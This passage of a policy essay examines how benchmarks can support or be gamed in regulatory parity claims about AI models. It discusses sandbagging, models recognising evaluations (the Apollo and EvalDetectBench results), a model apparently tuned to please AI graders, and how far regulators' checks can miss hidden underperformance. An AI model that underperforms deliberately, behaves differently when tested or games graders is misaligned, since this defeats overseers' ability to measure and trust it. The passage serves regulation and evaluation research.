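DeepSeek's R1-Distill models did keep their advantage after equal preparation, so the method doesn't make every model look the same. DeepSeek had trained them on the written reasoning of a much stronger model. But the main comparisons used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and they don't show that reinforcement learning adds little to frontier models. Frontier models have since solved problems that they couldn't have solved just by being familiar with a test format.

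### Real skill or familiarity with the test

A developer can reasonably object that practice builds skill. A model that has practised repairing thousands of programs may well have become better at it, and a legal test of capability should count that improvement. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this kind of preparation to high-altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to prepare.

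The gain matters only if it carries over to work outside the test. One way to check is to change the form of the questions, as with ARC Challenge. A lead that depends on having options labelled A to D is not evidence of greater knowledge.

Another way to check for tuning to a benchmark is to look at tests the developer wasn't aiming for. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Chatbot Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B 23.5% of the time on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard. With 70% Arena data, the model won 49.9% of the time, but its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair, and MMLU is also a rather indirect test of whether a chatbot's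 answers have improved. New conversations from people who don't use the leaderboard would be a better test.

Equal preparation gives clearer evidence when a lead remains than when it disappears, because the preparation can teach the skill being tested. About 100,000 questions from other tests are unlikely to teach an older model much of the general knowledge in MMLU, so it probably caught up there by learning the format. But 600,000 maths examples could teach it some maths, so the newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K may have partly reflected real skill that the older models then acquired too.

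Checking whether a model repeats a benchmark's mistakes can sometimes reveal that it was tuned to that benchmark. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that many of the highest-scoring speech recognition models on two public benchmarks tended to reproduce the official transcript even when the recording contradicted it. A model could not learn to do that by getting better at recognizing words. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) used four such checks, and most models failed at least one. Different checks flagged different models, so passing one is not enough to show that a model wasn't tuned to the benchmark.

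Keeping test questions secret gives limited protection against tuning, because a developer can still prepare for the format and subject if they resemble those of a public test. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, has a published set of questions and a secret set designed to be alike, so that a model trained on the published questions will do noticeably better on those. Comparing the two scores is a good way to detect memorised answers, but a model trained on Thai legal exam questions in general would do well on both sets. To detect this kind of tuning, the secret test has to measure the same ability with questions in a different form.

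### Registered plans, full reporting and equal preparation

Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance so that they can't choose their outcome after seeing the data. A company making a parity claim could do the same by filing a plan with the regulator before the tests begin. The plan would need to fix:

- the exact version of each model;
- the benchmarks, and how to combine the scores;
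- the prompts, tools, token budget and number of attempts for each model;
- the number of runs, and what happens if one crashes;
- the margin and the statistical test.

A company could still try out many plans in private and register the one that gives the result it wants. A regulator can limit this by choosing some of the benchmarks itself, or by drawing new questions after the company has filed its plan. Even without these measures, registration would be worthwhile, because it takes little effort and would prevent the company from switching models or dropping a test halfway through.

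Requiring a company to report every run would keep it from choosing only the favorable ones. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. A parity rule needs a narrower reporting requirement, because developers test unfinished models constantly and nobody would read thousands of results. The company could report every complete run of the two registered versions, including runs from before it filed the plan, and compare the averages. In the example with ten runs of each model, averaging would remove the 4.9-point shift. The regulator would need access to the company's test logs to check that no unfavorable runs are missing.

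Neither measure corrects for tuning, but preparing all the models equally can help. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks. Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. After equal preparation, a model's rank on one benchmark is therefore a better guide to its rank on others. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters.

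A company can prepare two models equally only if it can train both. That should be possible when it compares its new model with its own older one, as it usually will under the code of practice, but not when the reference is a rival's closed model. Scores also depend on the training data and settings. Wang and Heckel found that a small model's score on a 500-problem maths test varied by more than 16 points depending on which training data they used. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to lower the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) for several models because the standard rate made them worse. A company could choose a bad rate to lower its candidate's score, so each model should have its own rate, chosen using separate questions.

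A candidate should have to pass a not-above test both as released and after equal preparation. If only the test after equal preparation were required, a company could admit that its new model scores 7 points higher, show that the lead vanishes once both models have had the same training, and conclude that the new model is no more capable. But people will use the model as released. If the old model is closed, an attacker can't give it the missing training, so the new one is more useful to them. The comparison after equal preparation is also needed, because a new model may look no better as released only because the company tuned the old one more heavily to the test.

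## When a low score is the advantage

A provider benefits from low scores when it is trying to escape the EU's systemic-risk duties, or to skip outside evaluation under the code of practice, even though high scores help to sell a model. Low scores are also easier to produce, because raising a score takes better training or more computing, while any provider can lower one by putting less effort into the test. The temptation to do so is probably strongest for a provider just above the threshold. A much weaker model would qualify on its true scores, and officials would be unlikely to believe that a market leader had fallen far behind.

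### Four causes of a low score

The provider claims that its model scores low because it can't do the tasks, but this is the hardest explanation to prove. One good result is enough to show that a model can do something, while a bad result may only show that the tester used the wrong prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system can't perform a dangerous task.

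An honest tester may also underestimate what a model can do. In the Joint Research Centre trial, DeepSeek-R1 ran out of tokens and got 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing would give about 25%. Its 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have exempted it at the first step of the tiered procedure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI underestimated models on a cybersecurity test because the models sometimes refused to continue or stopped engaging with the task.

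A provider could get the same low score on purpose by choosing poor prompts or a small token budget, and no one could tell the motive from the score alone. The motive matters for penalties, but the model's legal status should depend only on what it can do.

Finally, a model may do worse when it recognises a test, which is one form of what researchers call sandbagging. Research has shown that developers can make a model score low on selected tests, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when OpenAI pushed it to. A model could also underperform by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability from a model may only hide it.

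### The Joint Research Centre proposal's answers

Hobbhahn and colleagues expected some providers to try to get low scores. They thought a provider might make its model worse on every benchmark, or only on the one that would reduce the overall score the most.

The tiered procedure makes the second option easy. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest overall score in the trial, 3.11 against a threshold of 0.99. Under the formula, it would have stayed above the threshold even with a zero on MMLU-Pro, but under the tiered procedure, a drop from 79.2% to just under 65% on that test would have exempted it without its taking the others. A regulator could prevent this by requiring any provider that contests the presumption to run the full set of tests.

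The proposal's main deterrent is reputation, because a low score makes a model look bad to customers. That works only if customers see the score. Under the European Commission's code, what signatories send to the AI Office falls under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, so a provider could advertise a high score and file a lower one, and both could be accurate if the test settings differed. Even if the regulator published the filed score, the provider could tell customers that the official test uses basic settings. Reputation probably does stop companies from making the product itself worse, but it gives them little reason to test a good product well for the regulator.

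Hobbhahn and colleagues would also ban providers from training on the test sets, whether to raise scores or to lower them. The ban is easy to justify because no honest provider needs to do this. But it covers only training on the test questions, so it doesn't stop a provider from running the test badly or lowering the score in some other way.

They suggest that statistical analysis could expose violations, but don't specify a method. One option is to predict each score from the model's other scores and look for results far below the prediction. Zhu's predictions from eleven benchmarks had a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. In the Joint Research Centre trial, one standard deviation on GPQA-diamond was about 15 points. If GPQA-diamond scores could be predicted equally accurately, and the regulator flagged only the 2.5% of honest models that fell furthest below their predicted scores,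 a provider could take about 14 points off a typical score without being noticed. This check also can't detect a model that underperforms evenly on every benchmark, because its scores look like those of a weaker model.

Whistleblowers are the proposal's other means of detection. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter thought existing legal protections were too limited, and asked the AI Office for a dedicated channel that allows anonymous reports. The office opened one in November 2025. It should help most when a manager has told engineers to lower a score, because several people will know about the instruction. There may be nothing to report if the team never tried a better prompt, and perhaps nobody at the company will know if the model underperforms without anyone intending it.

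The strongest measure is the rule that replaces the provider's result with the regulator's if the regulator's is substantially better. The rule applies only when the regulator uses the methods the provider claimed to use, so it doesn't affect a provider that openly used weak methods. It also needs a numerical threshold for "substantially", because two runs of the same model on GPQA-diamond could differ by about 4 points by chance under the assumptions used earlier.

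A better rule would count the higher score whenever the regulator used reasonable methods, even if the provider hadn't thought of them. A model could then lose an exemption without the provider being at fault. The regulator would have to rerun the reference model with the same methods.

### Volkswagen's test and the road

Car makers have faced a similar temptation. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software detected tests from the position of the wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. It switched on the full pollution controls during tests and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted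 amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers found the gap by measuring the same cars' emissions in the laboratory and on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments. In 2014 the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

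Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested updated cars and still found too much pollution. The company admitted what it had done in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. By then, its innocent explanation had lasted more than a year despite good measurements against it.

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have also had to pass a test on public roads. At first they could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. In 2020 the allowance for new models fell to 1.43 times the limit, to cover measurement error. Traffic, hills and weather make a road test much harder for a car's software to recognise than a fixed laboratory cycle. An AI regulator could similarly open ordinary customer accounts and give the deployed model realistic tasks.

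The comparison is useful but fails in several ways:

- On the road, engineers can measure the pollution that the law is meant to limit. A model's everyday use shows only what people have asked it to do. It can reveal an ability that the test missed, but it can't show that the model has no others.
- Volkswagen wanted low emissions both for the regulator and for its advertising. An AI provider that files low scores still has to persuade customers that its model is good, which may leave contrary evidence in public.
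- Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test-detecting software, so investigators could look for it in the code. Nobody writes a model's weights line by line, and a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone planning it.

### How often models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests. Of these, 413 did, and the other 333 came from real conversations and coding sessions. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the accuracy measure, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three closed families, the newest model did best.

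The researchers asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often models think about this unprompted. They also assumed the models answered honestly. The style of the transcripts also affected the answers, since all the models compared tended to judge conversations with Claude to be more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models.

Models sometimes raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. At the same high reasoning setting, written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, it did so in 50.6%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed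 suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

More realistic tasks seem to reduce the problem. When OpenAI replayed its own employees' coding tasks with simulated tools, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. Some of the cases in the original work must be false alarms, because nobody was testing the models.

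None of these figures shows that models score lower on capability benchmarks when they recognise them. Apollo tests for deception, and a strange scenario gives a model more reason for suspicion than a maths question does. Recognition could also raise a score, for instance if the model looks for a way to cheat. If a model reasons about how it will be graded during a test, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like a contaminated one. For a parity test, a direct check would be to present the same tasks once as a benchmark and once as ordinary requests. If the model does clearly worse on the benchmark version and the difficulty hasn't changed, the regulator shouldn't rely on the lower score.

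### Checks a regulator can make

| Check | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run the submitted tests again | False results and unusually bad runs | Repeats any weak settings, unless the regulator improves them |
| Confirm that the tested and deployed models are the same | A weaker version used for the test | Filters can change the answers even when the weights match |
| Compare submitted scores with marketing claims | One figure for customers and another for officials | Different settings may explain the gap |
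| Look for results out of line with related benchmarks | Underperformance on one or two tests | Misses even underperformance |
| Train the model further before testing it | Ability that prompts don't bring out | Needs training access and may teach new skills |

Marketing claims are easy to check and can be very informative. Suppose, for example, that Anthropic claimed under the code that Mythos 5.2 was no more capable at cyberattacks than Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's launch figures, reported by Help Net Security, Mythos found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, while Opus found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Anthropic's own announcement would be strong evidence against the claim. A regulator could require providers to file every score they publish, with the settings used, and to explain any large difference from the submitted scores.

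A regulator can compare digital fingerprints of the weights to check whether two models are the same, but this is harder to confirm when customers may get answers from more than one model. When a filter blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.2, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers of an earlier version had to search separate logs to find out which model had done each task. Depending on the settings, they could also get a refusal and had to decide whether to count it as a failure.

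Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that silently lowered the quality of its answers when it detected work on frontier language models, as Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* recounts. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, but a tester who hadn't read the documentation could have mistaken a degraded answer for a lack of ability. Anthropic had revised the safeguard by 11 June 2026, two days after launch, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026).

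The tested version can also be stronger than the released one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes a disclosure that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the model Anthropic released. Testing the stronger version is a cautious choice for a safety test. But if a company later used that version's score for its reference model, a new candidate would look weaker by comparison than it should.

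Reading a model's answers for signs of underperformance is less promising. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists plausible signs, such as uneven results on equally hard tasks, correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, and benchmark scores below real-world performance. All of these can have innocent causes. OpenAI also notes that a model's actions alone may not show whether a poor result was deliberate.

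The best evidence comes from a contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, mostly at AISI. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team tried to identify them. After 160 hours, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It missed an underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Measurements of the models' internal activity gave some useful signals, but also false alarms.

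The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly, even though training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored full performance in every underperforming model. Training on other tests didn't reliably work. Scores sometimes rose for harmless models too, so an increase didn't prove that a model had been underperforming.

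This is less of a problem for a parity test than it looks, because the regulator needs to know what the candidate can do and can use the higher score without accusing anyone. The regulator should give the reference model the same training, and the ban on training with test questions would need an exception to allow it.

These results are encouraging but limited. The contest used only ten models, counting a practice round, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models that underperform for reasons of their own may be harder to restore. Each underperforming model also had to score at least 10 percentage points below its ability on some test, twice the 5-point margin used in many of the examples above, so the contest doesn't show how well testers would detect smaller gaps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the method may not suit open-ended tasks,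 where a perfect example is hard to write, and that outside testers can't always train the models they examine.

Time is another constraint. The code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo had three days with Astra. It concluded that low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and the model showed so much awareness of being tested. A regulator deciding whether a low capability score is genuine will need more than three days, as well as permission to train the model.

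## What independent comparisons have found

Developers often publish scores that put a new model level with the leading models. Outside testers have checked several of these claims, usually with tests the developer didn't choose and sometimes with questions the developer had never seen.

### CAISI's evaluations in 2025

In September 2025 the US government's main AI tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, published its first comparison of American and Chinese models. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

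CAISI (2025) then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These are six of its eight results, in percent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
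| CVE-Bench (software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

An evaluator who ran only the first three tests would have found Kimi less than a point behind GPT-5 on average, but the average gap on the last three is 18 points. Kimi beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks and lost to it on Cybench.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

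CAISI (2026) compared its own results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro with the developer's. The figures in DeepSeek's technical report indicated that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4 Pro's lead over Opus 4.6 |
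|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 100% | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 99% | 94% | 96% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 96% | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| GPQA-diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | −16 |
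| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | −17 |

In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used a version that only a few outside parties may have seen. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16.5 points on average across these two tests but led by 1.8 points across the five maths and science tests.

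This looks like contamination or tuning to public benchmarks, although V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Another possible explanation is that the model is worse at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions.

To express these scores as a gap in months, CAISI used a simple form of item response theory, in which the chance of success depends only on the model's ability and the task's difficulty. It estimated the abilities using results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving each of five subject areas equal weight. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI then plotted the abilities against release dates and looked at how much earlier American models had reached the same level.

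In CAISI's data, V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28, Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28. These scores imply that on a task V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 has about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance. The much cheaper GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46. If the errors are independent, V4 Pro's lead over it is 51 ± 54 points, which is not quite enough to establish which model is better.

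The choice of tests affects the estimated lag more than the margins of error do. If American developers took about eight months to gain the 460 points between V4 Pro's level and GPT-5.5's, a 28-point margin of error equals about half a month of progress. Switching from DeepSeek's benchmarks to CAISI's changed the estimated lag by six months.

### Objections to CAISI's choices

CAISI has a stake in the results of its comparisons. The government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI's 2025 announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary's conclusion that "American AI dominates". PortBench is private, so nobody outside CAISI can check the results. A Chinese institute with its own private tests might reach a different conclusion.

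The weighting is also open to question. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, so V4 Pro's poor score on that one benchmark represented a whole subject area. CAISI also ran the agent tests with a generic scaffold and a fixed token budget, which may not have suited every model. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

CAISI has reasonable answers to some of this. It says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't select them by their results. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own GPQA-diamond score, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. ARC-AGI-2 comes from an outside foundation, and V4 Pro trailed by as much there as on CAISI's own test. The finding that V4 Pro trails therefore seems sound, but the eight-month figure depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. If CAISI published its list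 of benchmarks before each evaluation, outsiders could confirm that it had kept to the list.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI next compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with its developer's claims. Z.ai placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall capability level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. The standard error of that 19-point gap is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

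GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 scored almost the same on public exams. On GPQA-diamond, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. To avoid underrating GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the maths tests, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

The lag had apparently shrunk from eight months to six since DeepSeek V4 Pro. But ARC-AGI-2 wasn't among the tests this time, so the change may partly reflect a set of tests that was easier for Chinese models.

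CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AISI ran 70 narrow cyber evaluations and also found GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6. Although the two institutes cooperate, their agreement on the same reference model is still much better evidence about cyber capabilities than either result alone.

They tested Moonshot's next model together. Kimi K3 had ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a less flattering picture:

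| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

The first result is clear despite the small number of tasks. If Kimi K3 could exploit more than about 7% of such flaws, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all 41. The last result, 1 success versus 6 in ten attempts each, is weaker, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time.

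The joint assessment covered only cyber capabilities, so it does not prove the general ranking wrong. But a regulator who treated third place on a general index as evidence of third place in hacking would have been badly wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind overall and did better on benchmarks than in practice. That is one commentator's judgment, but his estimate is close to the lag CAISI measured for GLM-5.2.

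### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work

Two models can also reach similar index scores at about the same time and still differ in practice. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a study of six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including research and the analysis of a data center. People graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. No model fully met the standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

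Other comparisons of these two models disagree about which is ahead. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Fable scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Astra second with 62, 5 points above its predecessor. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable's lead disappears if it runs at a lower reasoning setting.

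| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's figures | Astra ahead by 5.5 points |
| Epoch AI's index | Roughly level |
| Artificial Analysis's index, Fable at its highest setting | Fable ahead by 3 points |
| Artificial Analysis's index, Fable at a lower setting | Level at 62 |
| Epoch AI's work tasks, marked by hand | Fable ahead by 17 points |

OpenAI's comparison is flawed because the two models' scores cover different sets of tasks. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. If Astra's average on those nine was 60 points higher than on the full test, they would account for 4.8 points of its 5.5-point lead. A 60-point difference would be surprisingly large, but comparing both models on the same 113 tasks would show how much of the lead comes from the other nine.

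Epoch AI's study is closer to what an employer cares about, and it is hard to tune a model to one organisation's internal work. But the results also reflect that organisation's needs and taste. The precision of the 17-point gap depends on the number of tasks and how much the gap varied between them. If the gap had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the 95% interval would be about ±25 points with five tasks and ±9 points with twenty.

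Mowshowitz offers a possible explanation for the discrepancy. Most of the user feedback on Astra was negative, and he describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also thinks it is very good at pleasing AI graders. Human markers would penalise it for misunderstanding the user and might not be swayed by what pleases AI graders. This evidence is informal but fits the results.

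The study is good evidence that two models can tie on an index and still perform differently at a particular kind of work. Only similar results from several unrelated organisations would show that Fable is the more capable model in general.

### Equal scores for GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also sells a cheaper line of models called Sol. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of Astra's cost per task. Astra had been joint first on the index about ten weeks earlier, in September, according to Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

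The equal score means that the two models' weighted average results were the same to the nearest point. The index gives a quarter of its weight to each of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra don't seem to be equal at coding. According to Artificial Analysis's September report on GPT-6.1 Sol, that model was 2 points below GPT-6 Astra on a separate index of coding agents. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about software. If the index's scale didn't change in between, GPT-6.2 Sol is about 5 points behind GPT-6 Astra. The test that caused the drop isn't part of the main index, so it didn't affect the overall score. However, OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks put GPT-6.2 Sol ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

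Five percent of the index's weight also goes to caution, measured by how well a model avoids giving false answers when it doesn't know. GPT-6 Astra's rate of such answers was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the current weights, a drop that large would add about 2 points, as much as GPT-6.2 Sol gained over its predecessor, even if the model couldn't do anything new.

Equal scores also don't mean equal risk. For the price of one attempt with GPT-6 Astra, someone could make about six with Sol. If each attempt at a task has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is 47%. Sol's lower price doesn't show how much computation went into training it, so it wouldn't help a regulator apply a threshold based on training operations.

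### How well scores predict results on new tests

Despite these disagreements, general scores predict a good deal about how models perform on other measures. Ho and colleagues' index was a good predictor of the length of tasks models could complete. Zhu's average of eleven benchmarks also predicted scores well on the work benchmark, which was not included in the average.

CAISI's figures allow a small additional check, because PortBench was new to every developer. These are the seven models with scores on all three tests, from its two 2026 reports:

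| Model | GPQA-diamond | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9% | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9% | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4% | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4% | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87% | 73% | 41% |

OpenAI had abandoned SWE-bench Verified as contaminated and faulty, but it still put 19 of the 21 possible pairs of models in the same order as PortBench. One exception was GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, which were close. The other was more serious, since Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 17 on PortBench. GPQA-diamond was much less useful, because six of the models scored between 90% and 96% on it while their PortBench scores ranged from 42% to 80%.

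The two software tests measure related skills, so predicting one score from the other is easier than using a general index to predict performance on an unfamiliar job. The check is also rough because it covers only seven models.

Results on one overall ranking can fail to predict results on another. In October 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst described a DeepSeek model as delivering "comparable performance" to the leaders because it scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis revised its index so that 60% of the weight went to tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Stronger American models may also have widened the gap, so the private tests probably don't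 explain all of the change.

Closed American models don't always do best on new tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes an experiment by the Israeli company A Security, which built websites with planted flaws so that no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86% per run, and the other closed models did worse. But each site had 14 flaws, and the scores match 13 and 12 flaws, so the lead may amount to one flaw. The only closed models tested came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and every model worked inside A Security's own system of four agents. The result is a reason not to assume that Chinese models will always do worse on unseen tests, but it is weak evidence about overall capability.

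### How large a gap benchmarks can detect

Benchmarks seem able to detect a lag of about six months, provided they include held-out tests and long agent tasks. CAISI found a lag of six months for GLM-5.2 and eight months for V4 Pro, and Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Most of V4 Pro's lag disappeared on benchmarks chosen by its developer.

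Evaluators can detect smaller gaps in a single field if they run enough tests. CAISI and AISI, the latter using 70 evaluations, both matched GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to a model about four months older.

Gaps of two or three months are much less reliable. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra, and Astra 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. By 9 September, Fable 5.1 and Astra were level, and Astra led Sol by 6 points. The scores probably changed because Artificial Analysis was revising its index that month. Astra's lead over Sol would have been within a legal margin of 5 points on the first date but not on the second.

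The top model on Epoch AI's index typically holds first place for about seven weeks, so most comparisons between the top models involve score differences too small to be reliable. Benchmarks can usually distinguish a model in the leading group from one that is half a year behind. That may be enough to decide whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced under the AI Act, but not which of two leading models is more capable.

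## Writing a rule around a measure that can be gamed

When CAISI and Epoch AI compared models, the developers mostly wanted high scores. Once an exemption depends on a low score, some developers will behave differently, and a benchmark that was a good measure of capability may become a poor one.

### Goodhart's law

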